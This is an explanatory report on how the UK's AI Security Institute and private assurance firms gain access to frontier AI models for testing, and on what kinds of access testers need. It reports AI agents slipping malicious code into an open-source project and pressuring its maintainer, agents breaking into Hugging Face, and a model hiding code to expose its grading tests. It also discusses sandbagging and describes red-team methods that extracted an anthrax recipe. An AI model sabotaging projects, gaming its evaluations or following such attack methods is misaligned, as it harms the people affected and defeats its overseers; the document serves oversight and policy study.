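# Government access to frontier AI models for independent testing, and the UK's 2026 priority on model access

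## Who tests frontier models independently, and how does a test proceed?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known in 2026 are Claude, from the American company Anthropic, the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini. Each consists mainly of a long list of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so these companies keep the weights on computers they control. They give customers access through an API, an interface that lets a program send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

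A model's abilities emerge from training rather than being programmed one by one, so a developer finds out what a new model can do mostly by trying it. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Some evaluations measure a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer network. Others test the safeguards, meaning the trained refusals and the filters on inputs and outputs that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers run both kinds before release, when weaknesses are easier to fix and the public cannot yet exploit them.

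A developer testing its own product has a stake in the result, because a serious problem found a week before launch means a delay. Outsiders often have only the company's word for how hard it looked. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework". There is some support for his view, as AISI staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all employ safety teams. The gaps don't prove that the companies tested carelessly, since a company may know about a weakness and release the model anyway.

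The doubt grew in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to the government about the break-in. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, the chair asked how confident ministers were in the developers' own pre-release evaluations and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

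### Governments, non-profits and firms

An external evaluator is any tester outside the developer, and some belong to governments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is among the largest government testers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes. Government bodies can add knowledge of real threats, much of it secret. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory among the institute's partners, and says the institute cannot publish its methods in full because the work is sensitive.

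Non-profit evaluators have no state backing or access to government secrets, but they also don't answer to ministers. METR, in California, is known for measuring how long a task AI agents (models that run programs and use tools over many steps) can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, looks for signs that models deceive the people who use or oversee them. The line between non-profits and firms is not always clear. Apollo began as a non-profit, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) lists it among the firms.

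Developers, buyers and users also pay commercial firms for AI assurance, which means measuring, checking and reporting whether an AI system is trustworthy, through testing, audits or document reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the British cluster of think tanks and assurance providers, as these firms are called, supports 12,500 jobs and contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy. Only a small part of that can come from work on unreleased frontier models, because so few outsiders get access to them. In 2026, a government-backed consortium took up the question of what assurance providers would need to see. A provider that hopes for repeat business from a developer also has a reason to be lenient with that developer.

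### The AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, and he recalled that the pace had surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

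According to its blog, the AI Security Institute had begun testing models by February 2024 under pre-deployment access, meaning access before the developer releases the model. In April 2024 it agreed with its new US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and by the end of that year the two had published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) connected the change with a turn towards defence and national security.

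All of this testing depends on voluntary agreements with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that granting this power would take legislation. In its July 2026 annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) listed access agreements with "the major frontier developers" among the year's achievements, but did not give their terms. Such agreements can fail under pressure. In autumn 2026, AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House intervened.

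Accounts differ on how much the agreements let AISI see. The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but a New York Times article carried by The Star in May 2026 reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. These accounts could both be true if the companies discuss their safety plans but not their training methods, but no published agreement shows whether this is the case. The public also cannot check how many of the important models AISI sees early. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*,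 2026).

DSIT put the institute's technical staff at over 100 in July 2026, up from a little over 30 in May 2024. They come from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Those below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, far less than an AI company would pay. Hiring from the industry raises a question about independence. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

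DSIT's budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 includes £240 million for AISI. That average of £60 million a year is close to the £66 million the institute gives on its website, and roughly eight times the $10 million or so that CAISI will receive this year. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The two sums make £360 million, but The Star gave the same total in May, months before the government promised the extra money, so the figures must cover different things and can't simply be added together. AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

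DSIT puts the number of advanced models tested at more than 30. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* already gave that figure in December 2025, so it is best read as a minimum.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute has no powers of its own and relies largely on persuasion, and the move brings it closer to the prime minister, the person it most needs to convince. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham directly at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant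 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

### From agreement to published summary

A pre-deployment test starts with the developer and tester agreeing on which model the tester will get, when, and what must stay confidential. The developer then gives the tester access to a near-final version. The developer may keep adjusting the model and its safeguards during testing, so the version released to the public may differ slightly from the one tested.

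Testing usually begins with automated evaluations because they are quick. By May 2025 AISI had built more than 80 of them for cyber abilities alone. For its test of criminal misuse, staff wrote requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, then reworded and repeated them to make a large dataset. They put these requests to a range of models, and another language model classified each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help, or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies points to weak refusal training. AISI acknowledged that the test covered only text, gave the model a single attempt at each request, and measured whether the model complied rather than whether its help would have been useful to a criminal.

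Automated tests also tend to underestimate what a model can do. A skilled attacker will rephrase requests, supply tools and try again, and the model may then do far better than it did on the standard questions. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. At AISI, cyber specialists and AI specialists work together to probe the model freely, and they also look for the least human help it needs to finish a task.

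AISI tests safeguards similarly, using a red team, a group that plays the attacker. In May 2026, reporters from The New York Times watched the red team ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

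Testers put agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to let them act without reaching outside systems. But Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that in late July 2026, during a routine AISI cyber test, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

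The testers then report to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," said Xander Davies, who leads the red team. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the same process, in which AISI's findings help companies strengthen safeguards and decide how to release a model. AISI cannot order a fix or delay a launch, so those decisions stay with the company. AISI often continues testing after release. It publishes some results but shares others only with certain government agencies and companies, so the public summary can be much less detailed than the report the developer received.

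### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

AISI published such a summary after its best-known test so far, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make it public, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its results six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

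One part of the test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI sorts its challenges by difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the expert level. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level.

Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks, called "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network that the attacker must take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model,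 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The three successes show that the model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how reliably, and the results are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

The model failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against treating this failure as reassuring, because the model got stuck in the range's office-computer sections and the test therefore revealed little about the model's skill with industrial controls.

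AISI staff had explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack and had given it network access. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own once somebody had let it into the network, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI also capped each attempt on the ranges at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker who could afford more tokens could expect better results than AISI measured.

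By 16 April, ministers had sent business leaders an open letter about AI-enabled cyber threats. The trade association techUK cited AISI's findings when it passed the letter on in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations from start to finish.

Two of the stages are missing from the public account. AISI did not publish when its access to Mythos Preview began, so readers cannot tell whether the testers had the model for months or only for the days around the announcement. It also did not publish what it told Anthropic, or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

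## What is the UK's 2026 priority on access?

AISI could examine Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic agreed to it. The British government wants AISI to keep testing the most advanced models before release. It also wants to help private assurance firms get the information they need about the systems they check. These are separate policies, set out across speeches, spending plans and a 2025 policy paper. The government does not appear to have published any document in 2026 that explicitly names access to AI models as a priority.

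In the House of Commons on 20 May 2026, an MP asked how the government was making sure that AI is developed responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named AISI, "a wider AI assurance sector" and regulation "at the point of use". Such regulation applies to the bank or hospital that uses an AI system, so it does little to give testers access to a developer's model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also separates access for governments from access for independent evaluators, and adds a third group, the cybersecurity researchers and companies that use models to defend networks.

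### The prime minister's guardrails

The nearest thing to a stated priority came on 30 November 2026, when Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, the MPs who question the prime minister. Burnham wants other countries to agree on four "guardrails" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI should serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

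Only the guardrail about independent experts concerns access. Byrne (2026), one of the MPs asking questions, published a transcript of the session in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In it, the prime minister goes further than the press release and suggests that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". That would be a big change, since somebody working inside a company could see training runs and internal documents that are not available through an API. But when he set out the principle, Burnham did not say whether he meant AISI staff, non-profits or commercial firms, or what the experts would have a right to see.

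The guardrails are also the government's opening position in a negotiation that it hopes will produce a "Manchester Compact". For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline. Byrne asked whether the developers would follow the principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about it. Burnham replied that the principles came partly from conversations with the companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. The Prime Minister's Office reported no commitment from any developer.

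The November Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. When the government announced the guardrails, it did not say how much of this money was for testing.

### Early access for the AI Security Institute

The UK government has committed £240 million to AISI. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, says the money will expand the institute's work on "frontier model testing, foundational safety and societal resilience". The report counts the models AISI has tested and the papers it has published, but sets no target for future access, such as a minimum number of days with a model before release or a list of developers that should take part.

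The public hears about access when ministers choose to mention it, which makes it hard to judge whether the policy is working. In January, Narayan declined to tell Parliament which developers had given AISI early access. In a speech on 12 October, he said AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). By then he had good news to share, because the American restriction had just ended.

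In the same speech, Narayan promised changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and somebody can review them properly. Those changes would give the government more information after something has gone wrong, but they would not give AISI a right to see a model beforehand. However, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that ministers had left open the option of putting pre-deployment testing into law.

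The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group that studies AI and data, thinks the voluntary arrangement has a second weakness. Its July report, summarised in MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), praised AISI's technical skill but found AISI disconnected from regulatory action. No regulator has to act even when AISI finds a serious problem. Burnham has meanwhile offered AISI's expertise to other countries. If they accept, more governments will rely on access that Britain has no right to.

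### What the 2025 roadmap offers assurance firms

The policy for private firms is older and more detailed. It comes from the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), which DSIT published on 3 September 2025, when Keir Starmer was prime minister. The roadmap is mainly about economic growth. Ministers reason that buyers will adopt AI faster if somebody independent has checked it, and they want British firms to sell that service. They thought the market could grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. (Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a similar figure but date it to 2030, five years too early.)

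The government found four things holding the market back: unclear quality, a shortage of skilled people, poor access to information, and too little innovation. On access, it listed five kinds of information that an assurance firm may need:

- the requirements that set the limits of what the system does and how people use it
- the system's inputs, such as training data, and its outputs, such as answers to queries
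- the algorithm used to generate the model, and the model's parameters
- the arrangements for overseeing and changing the system, including how the company monitors, updates and repairs it after release
- documents describing how the company manages and governs the system

The list is broad. "Parameters" is another word for weights, so taken literally, the list includes what frontier developers guard most closely. But the government says only some services need "full, white box access", meaning access to a system's inner workings, while others need just the relevant documents. The roadmap doesn't specify which services need which level of access. DSIT left that to a consortium it planned to set up.

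According to the UK government, companies hold information back for several reasons. They worry about revealing commercial secrets, especially training data. They may prioritise releasing a product over having it checked, or may not realise that their system poses a risk. A company that doesn't know what an auditor needs may also fear sharing too much and weakening its own security. Some companies have never recorded the information in a form an outsider could use.

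Assurance firms told the government that poor access was already a barrier to their work. A firm that cannot see how developers make advanced systems will also struggle to design tests for the next generation of them.

The government proposed three possible remedies. The first is a secure technical environment, where an auditor can examine a system without exposing its secrets. The government's example is a pilot by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined using secure enclaves, protected hardware that hides a computation even from the machine's operator. The second is a formal transparency standard, such as IEEE 7001, which an international engineering body published in 2021. The third is government-backed guidelines, so that a company and its auditor start with the same expectations about what the company will share.

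A secure environment should reassure a company that worries about its secrets, and guidelines should help one that doesn't know what to hand over. None of the three measures does much about a company that would rather spend the time on its next release, which would take pressure from customers or the law. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes some commercial pressure from investors who ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, and from buyers who are starting to write AI governance into contracts. A large buyer may be able to push a small software supplier this way, but it is much less clear that a hospital or a council could push OpenAI.

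DSIT decided to begin with the guidelines. The consortium would first map what different assurance services need, and the map would inform the guidelines. Beyond that, DSIT promised in the roadmap only that "in the future, government will explore levers to implement these best practices." It named no lever and set no date. An assurance firm that a developer turned away before September 2025 has no more right to the information today than it had then.

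### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The consortium took nine months to arrive. DSIT launched it in June 2026 under the leadership of BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, which is the professional body for computing. Emma McGuigan chairs it and Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is vice-chair. The other core members, BCS announced, are:

- the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the organisations that issue certificates
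- the British Standards Institution (BSI)
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national institute for measurement
- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall

It will run for an initial period of one year. BCS has published five workstreams, each with something to deliver in that time.

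| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of the skills that assurance professionals need |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code, and a process for registration |
| Information access | "Requirements on information access" |
| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to fit with other countries' frameworks |
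| Building the profession | Recommendations on growth and on future professional status |

The information access workstream has to map what information each type of assurance activity needs, identify the barriers to getting it, and help prepare the guidelines. The word "requirements" could mislead, because BCS cannot require anything of developers. The deliverable will be a statement of what assurance firms need to see.

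It is also not entirely clear who should provide the information. BCS says the guidelines are for firms that commission assurance, and the roadmap also refers to information from "customers". By September, techUK's *One year on* (2026), the agenda for a progress meeting, described a map of what developers need to provide. A company that commissions assurance of a system it built is both customer and developer, but most organisations buy their AI, as techUK points out. Suppose a bank builds a customer service assistant on a model that it reaches through an API, then hires a firm to check the assistant. The bank can hand over its own instructions, test results and records of complaints, but not the model's training data or weights, which it never had. Guidelines for customers would not help the firm get that information, while guidelines for developers would at least set out what it should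 be able to ask for.

No frontier developer is among the core members, but Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could still be taking part as observers or through the Industry Advisory Group. BCS has not named the observers. TechUK, which leads the advisory group and says it will speak for companies "building, buying and deploying AI", has not published a list of the group's members. If no frontier developer is taking part, the consortium can find out what assurance firms want but will have to guess what developers would accept.

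Most of the assurance firms are also outside the core group. BSI is a partial exception, because it sells testing of algorithms and datasets as well as writing standards.

The progress meeting took place in London on 28 September 2026. The agenda shows work under way on the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information access, and sets aside time to discuss the remaining "sticking points" on sharing information. The consortium does not appear to have published a map, draft guidelines or any other finished product since then. It isn't late, as its first year lasts until June 2027. But the prime minister broke up DSIT, the department that created the consortium, in July, a month after the launch. techUK's September agenda still named DSIT as the consortium's supporter.

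### The Innovation Fund and the Centre for AI Measurement

The roadmap also promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), the money is for research, pilot projects and prototypes, with a focus on methods that work on highly capable AI. The fund concentrates on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy and is meant to work alongside AISI.

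DSIT said the fund's first round would open in spring 2026, and ministers repeated the date in January. Yet techUK's agenda for late September included a question about what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications", which suggests that the round was months late. In February, a peer asked what the government was doing to support innovation in AI assurance. The minister's March reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *New Businesses* (2026), mentioned the new Centre for AI Measurement but not the fund.

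The government announced that centre on 29 January 2026 and chose the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) to run it. Measurement is a problem for assurance firms because if two of them test the same product with different methods and reach different scores, a buyer can't tell which is right. NPL says it will develop and validate technical assurance tools, and help companies bring their own to market faster.

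*Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT), describes a contract worth £10.5 million before VAT that runs from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT awarded it to the National Physical Laboratory without a competition, on the grounds that there was no reasonable alternative. The centre must speed up the creation of new testing tools, research good ways to evaluate AI systems (particularly highly capable ones), help industry validate its assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. Its published targets are modest and include at least three research outputs a year.

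NPL calls the centre "a cornerstone" of the Innovation Fund, so the centre's £10.5 million may come out of the fund's £11 million, which would leave only about £500,000 for everyone else. But in January the government listed the fund and the centre as separate items, which suggests they have separate budgets. The published documents don't make clear which is right. Even if the budgets are separate, they total £21.5 million, about an eleventh of AISI's four-year budget.

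Neither the fund's published aims nor the centre's contract includes getting assurance firms access to frontier models. A firm can develop a test on any model whose weights are public and have NPL confirm that the test measures what it should. The firm would still need OpenAI's permission to run the test on an unreleased OpenAI model.

### The space between AISI and the assurance firms

AISI has access to models that almost nobody else outside the developers can see, but it concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and doesn't certify products. DSIT also put the certification of AI products outside the roadmap's scope. It considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, and chose to start with the people. A buyer could learn from any of these whether the checker is competent, but not whether the AI is safe.

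Assurance firms can check a finished product where people will use it, but they have no guaranteed access to the underlying model. A few outside evaluators have access to unreleased models through private agreements with developers, and the rest work with whatever their client can show them.

A hospital might want to use a frontier model to summarise patients' notes. AISI may have tested whether the model can attack computer networks or help someone make a weapon, but the hospital can learn very little from those results about whether the model will leave an allergy out of a summary. An assurance firm can test for that using the hospital's own records. But if the developer changes the model a month later, the firm may not know what changed or which tests to repeat. It can't rely on AISI for background information, because AISI doesn't publish everything it finds.

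Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more for these firms. They suggest Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, could become the industry's standard tool, which would lower costs for new firms. AISI could also help decide what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS could certify the firms that qualify. They accept that this goes beyond AISI's current remit and would take a deliberate political decision, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. Shared software and a certificate would help a British firm win work, but the developer would still decide whether that firm could examine its model.

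## What kinds of access do testers need?

A developer that agrees to an outside test must decide how much access to give the tester. There are many options, from an ordinary customer account to access to the numbers inside the model while it runs. How much access the tester needs depends on the question. One question that worries both governments and developers is whether a new model could help a novice with no laboratory training make a biological weapon.

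Testers need less access to show that a model can help with a harmful task than to show that it can't. If the model gives harmful instructions and a specialist confirms that they would work, the tester has found a problem, even with only a customer account. But a model that fails to help one tester might still help someone else. A filter may have blocked an answer that a different wording would get through, or the tester may have given up after ten attempts. Testers want deeper access mainly to rule out such explanations.

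The current debate about how much access is enough began with *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Casper and colleagues took three terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information or controls, and white-box access opens the full inner workings. They added a fourth term, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built and uses the model. They argued that black-box testing is too weak for a rigorous audit because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the tester thought of. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

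*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, because the same test works on any model and the results show how the system would behave in practice. The paper left open when an auditor needs stronger access. Two years later, many outsiders still lacked even early black-box access. Most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026).

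### From a customer account to a helpful-only model

A tester who uses the public API tests the whole product, including the model's trained refusals, the filters around it and the limits on use. With GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) that monitor the model's internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans some conversations and looks for suspicious patterns across several of them.

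Suppose a tester asks an AI product for help with a weapon 20 times and is refused every time. The tester can report that the product refused those requests on that day, but not why. The model may be unable to answer, may have been trained to refuse, or may have started a good answer that a filter cut off.

Twenty attempts are too few even to measure refusals. A product that helps 14% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of refusing all 20. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 refusals in a row. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that usage limits can make this impossible. A company may well also suspend a customer who keeps asking about weapons. AISI's red team needed thousands of automated prompts to get its anthrax recipe.

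A special account can solve the problem of numbers. The developer raises the limits, stops its systems from banning the tester, and lets the tester switch filters off. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the company turned off selected protections when AISI tested its biological safeguards in 2025, so that AISI could probe parts of the system separately. If the model answers 40 of 100 requests with the filters off and none with them on, the tester knows that the filters blocked those 40 and can start attacking the filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, which let testers develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones.

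A developer can switch off filters because they are separate programs, but can't switch off trained refusals, which are part of the model's weights. If the model still refuses with every filter off, the tester doesn't know whether it could have done the task.

For this, testers need a helpful-only model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI says it produces this behaviour through further training (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). Charnock and colleagues instead describe helpful-only models as versions that were never trained to avoid harm. The difference could matter because extra training to remove refusals might also change what the model can do, and outsiders have to rely on the developer to check that.

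OpenAI used helpful-only models to study almost exactly the novice question. Before it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it invited specialists to try biological scenarios of their own from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it only summarised. This evidence lets a tester say whether the underlying model has enough information to guide somebody through the task. But the novice scores are still experts' guesses, and a specialist may fill in, without noticing, a missing step that would stop a novice.

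Testing a helpful-only model doesn't make up for a poor test. In an evaluation of political influence campaigns, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with one of its risk thresholds. But the test used simulated people as targets, and the scores were close to the test's maximum. Anthropic called the result inconclusive.

Testers also need the safeguarded version, because customers can't buy the helpful-only model. If the helpful-only model gives dangerous help and the safeguarded version doesn't, the public is relying on the safeguards working and on nobody stealing the weights.

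### Token probabilities and hidden reasoning

A model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. (A token with score z gets a probability of e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens.) The system then picks a token according to these probabilities, and an ordinary API returns only that token. Developers can also show testers the probabilities, usually as logarithms ("log-probabilities").

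Testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs need far fewer repeated queries. If a model answers a multiple-choice question about laboratory technique correctly on 70 of 100 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. A tester who can see the probabilities may be able to read the rate off a single query. The difference is bigger for rare events. If a model starts to comply with a dangerous request once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who sees only text would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The probabilities also help with attacks, because they show whether a change to the prompt brought the model closer to answering, even when it still refused.

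The tester could then say that the model will almost never begin to help the novice, and give the probability that it will. But the method works best when the tester knows which words to look for, because a page of useful instructions can be worded in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. Models that reason before they answer are also harder to test this way. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester still has to sample different chains of reasoning.

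Testers also benefit from seeing the model's full reasoning text, called the chain of thought, which developers often hide from customers or show only as a summary. If the helpful-only model gives the novice a procedure that wouldn't work, the tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacked the knowledge or was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The full chain of thought may contain the correct step followed by a decision to leave it out.

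In 2025, METR had another AI model read GPT-5's reasoning. This helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also uncovered many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weaker evidence, since a model might not write down its intentions. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing it down, and testers can't tell which from the chain of thought.

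Access to a model's reasoning does not guarantee a clear result either. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the raw chain of thought, the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with safeguards removed. It wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated repeatedly, in one task hiding code in its submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark it. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It instead used the results of other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and the general trend in AI progress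 to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

### Fine-tuning, activations and weights

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A developer can offer this without giving the tester the weights. The tester uploads the examples, the developer's computers do the training, and the tester questions the altered model through an API.

For the novice question, a tester could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, instead of relying on the developer's helpful-only model, or to bring out knowledge that ordinary prompts don't reach. The tester has to choose the training examples carefully, because if they contain the dangerous instructions, the model may repeat them only because it has just learned them. If the examples teach it to answer harmless questions fully, and it then does the same for questions about weapons, it probably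 had the knowledge already. If it still can't help after a serious attempt at training, the tester has much stronger grounds for answering no than a list of failed prompts would give.

Testers can also use fine-tuning to check whether a safeguard lasts. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI studied this method in open-weight protein models, whose weights anyone can download. It reported in October 2026 that the method worked and was selective, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

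An alternative is for the developer to run the experiment and have outsiders review it. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, when it fine-tuned them to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them. It considered the work too demanding for most outsiders to repeat, so it invited outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI adopted some of the changes they recommended and explained why it rejected others. Such reviewers can judge the quality of the developer's experiment, but they don't learn what an experiment of their own would have found.

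Activations are the numbers that a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with each question. A researcher can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in the activations that go with honest or deceptive answers. If the model tells the novice something false and the probe finds the pattern for deception, the tester has a reason to suspect sandbagging even when the chain of thought looks innocent. However, a probe can be wrong, and finding information in the activations doesn't prove that the model could use it in an answer.

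A tester with enough control can change a model's activations as well as read them. In one of its own assessments, Anthropic tested a model for deception and biology knowledge while suppressing its internal representation of being in an evaluation. An outside tester with the same access could check whether the model becomes more helpful to a would-be weapon maker when it no longer seems to recognise a test.

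White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the model's output. Attackers can use gradients to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to overcome a refusal, instead of guessing at new wordings. According to Casper and colleagues, withstanding these attacks gives stronger assurance than withstanding attacks through text alone.

A tester who holds the weights can do all of this on their own computers, for as long as they like, without the developer watching or changing the model partway through. But testers don't strictly need to hold the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets the tester run any process on the model but not copy it. On their list of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks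 of AI, argues that access to the weights and to the computers that host the model matters most for serious risks that testing through an API can't identify.

Even with the weights, a tester could show only that the strongest methods they know didn't get the model to help a novice, not that it never will. Testers also need to learn from the developer what it trained the model on and which filters the finished product will have, because the weights don't reveal either.

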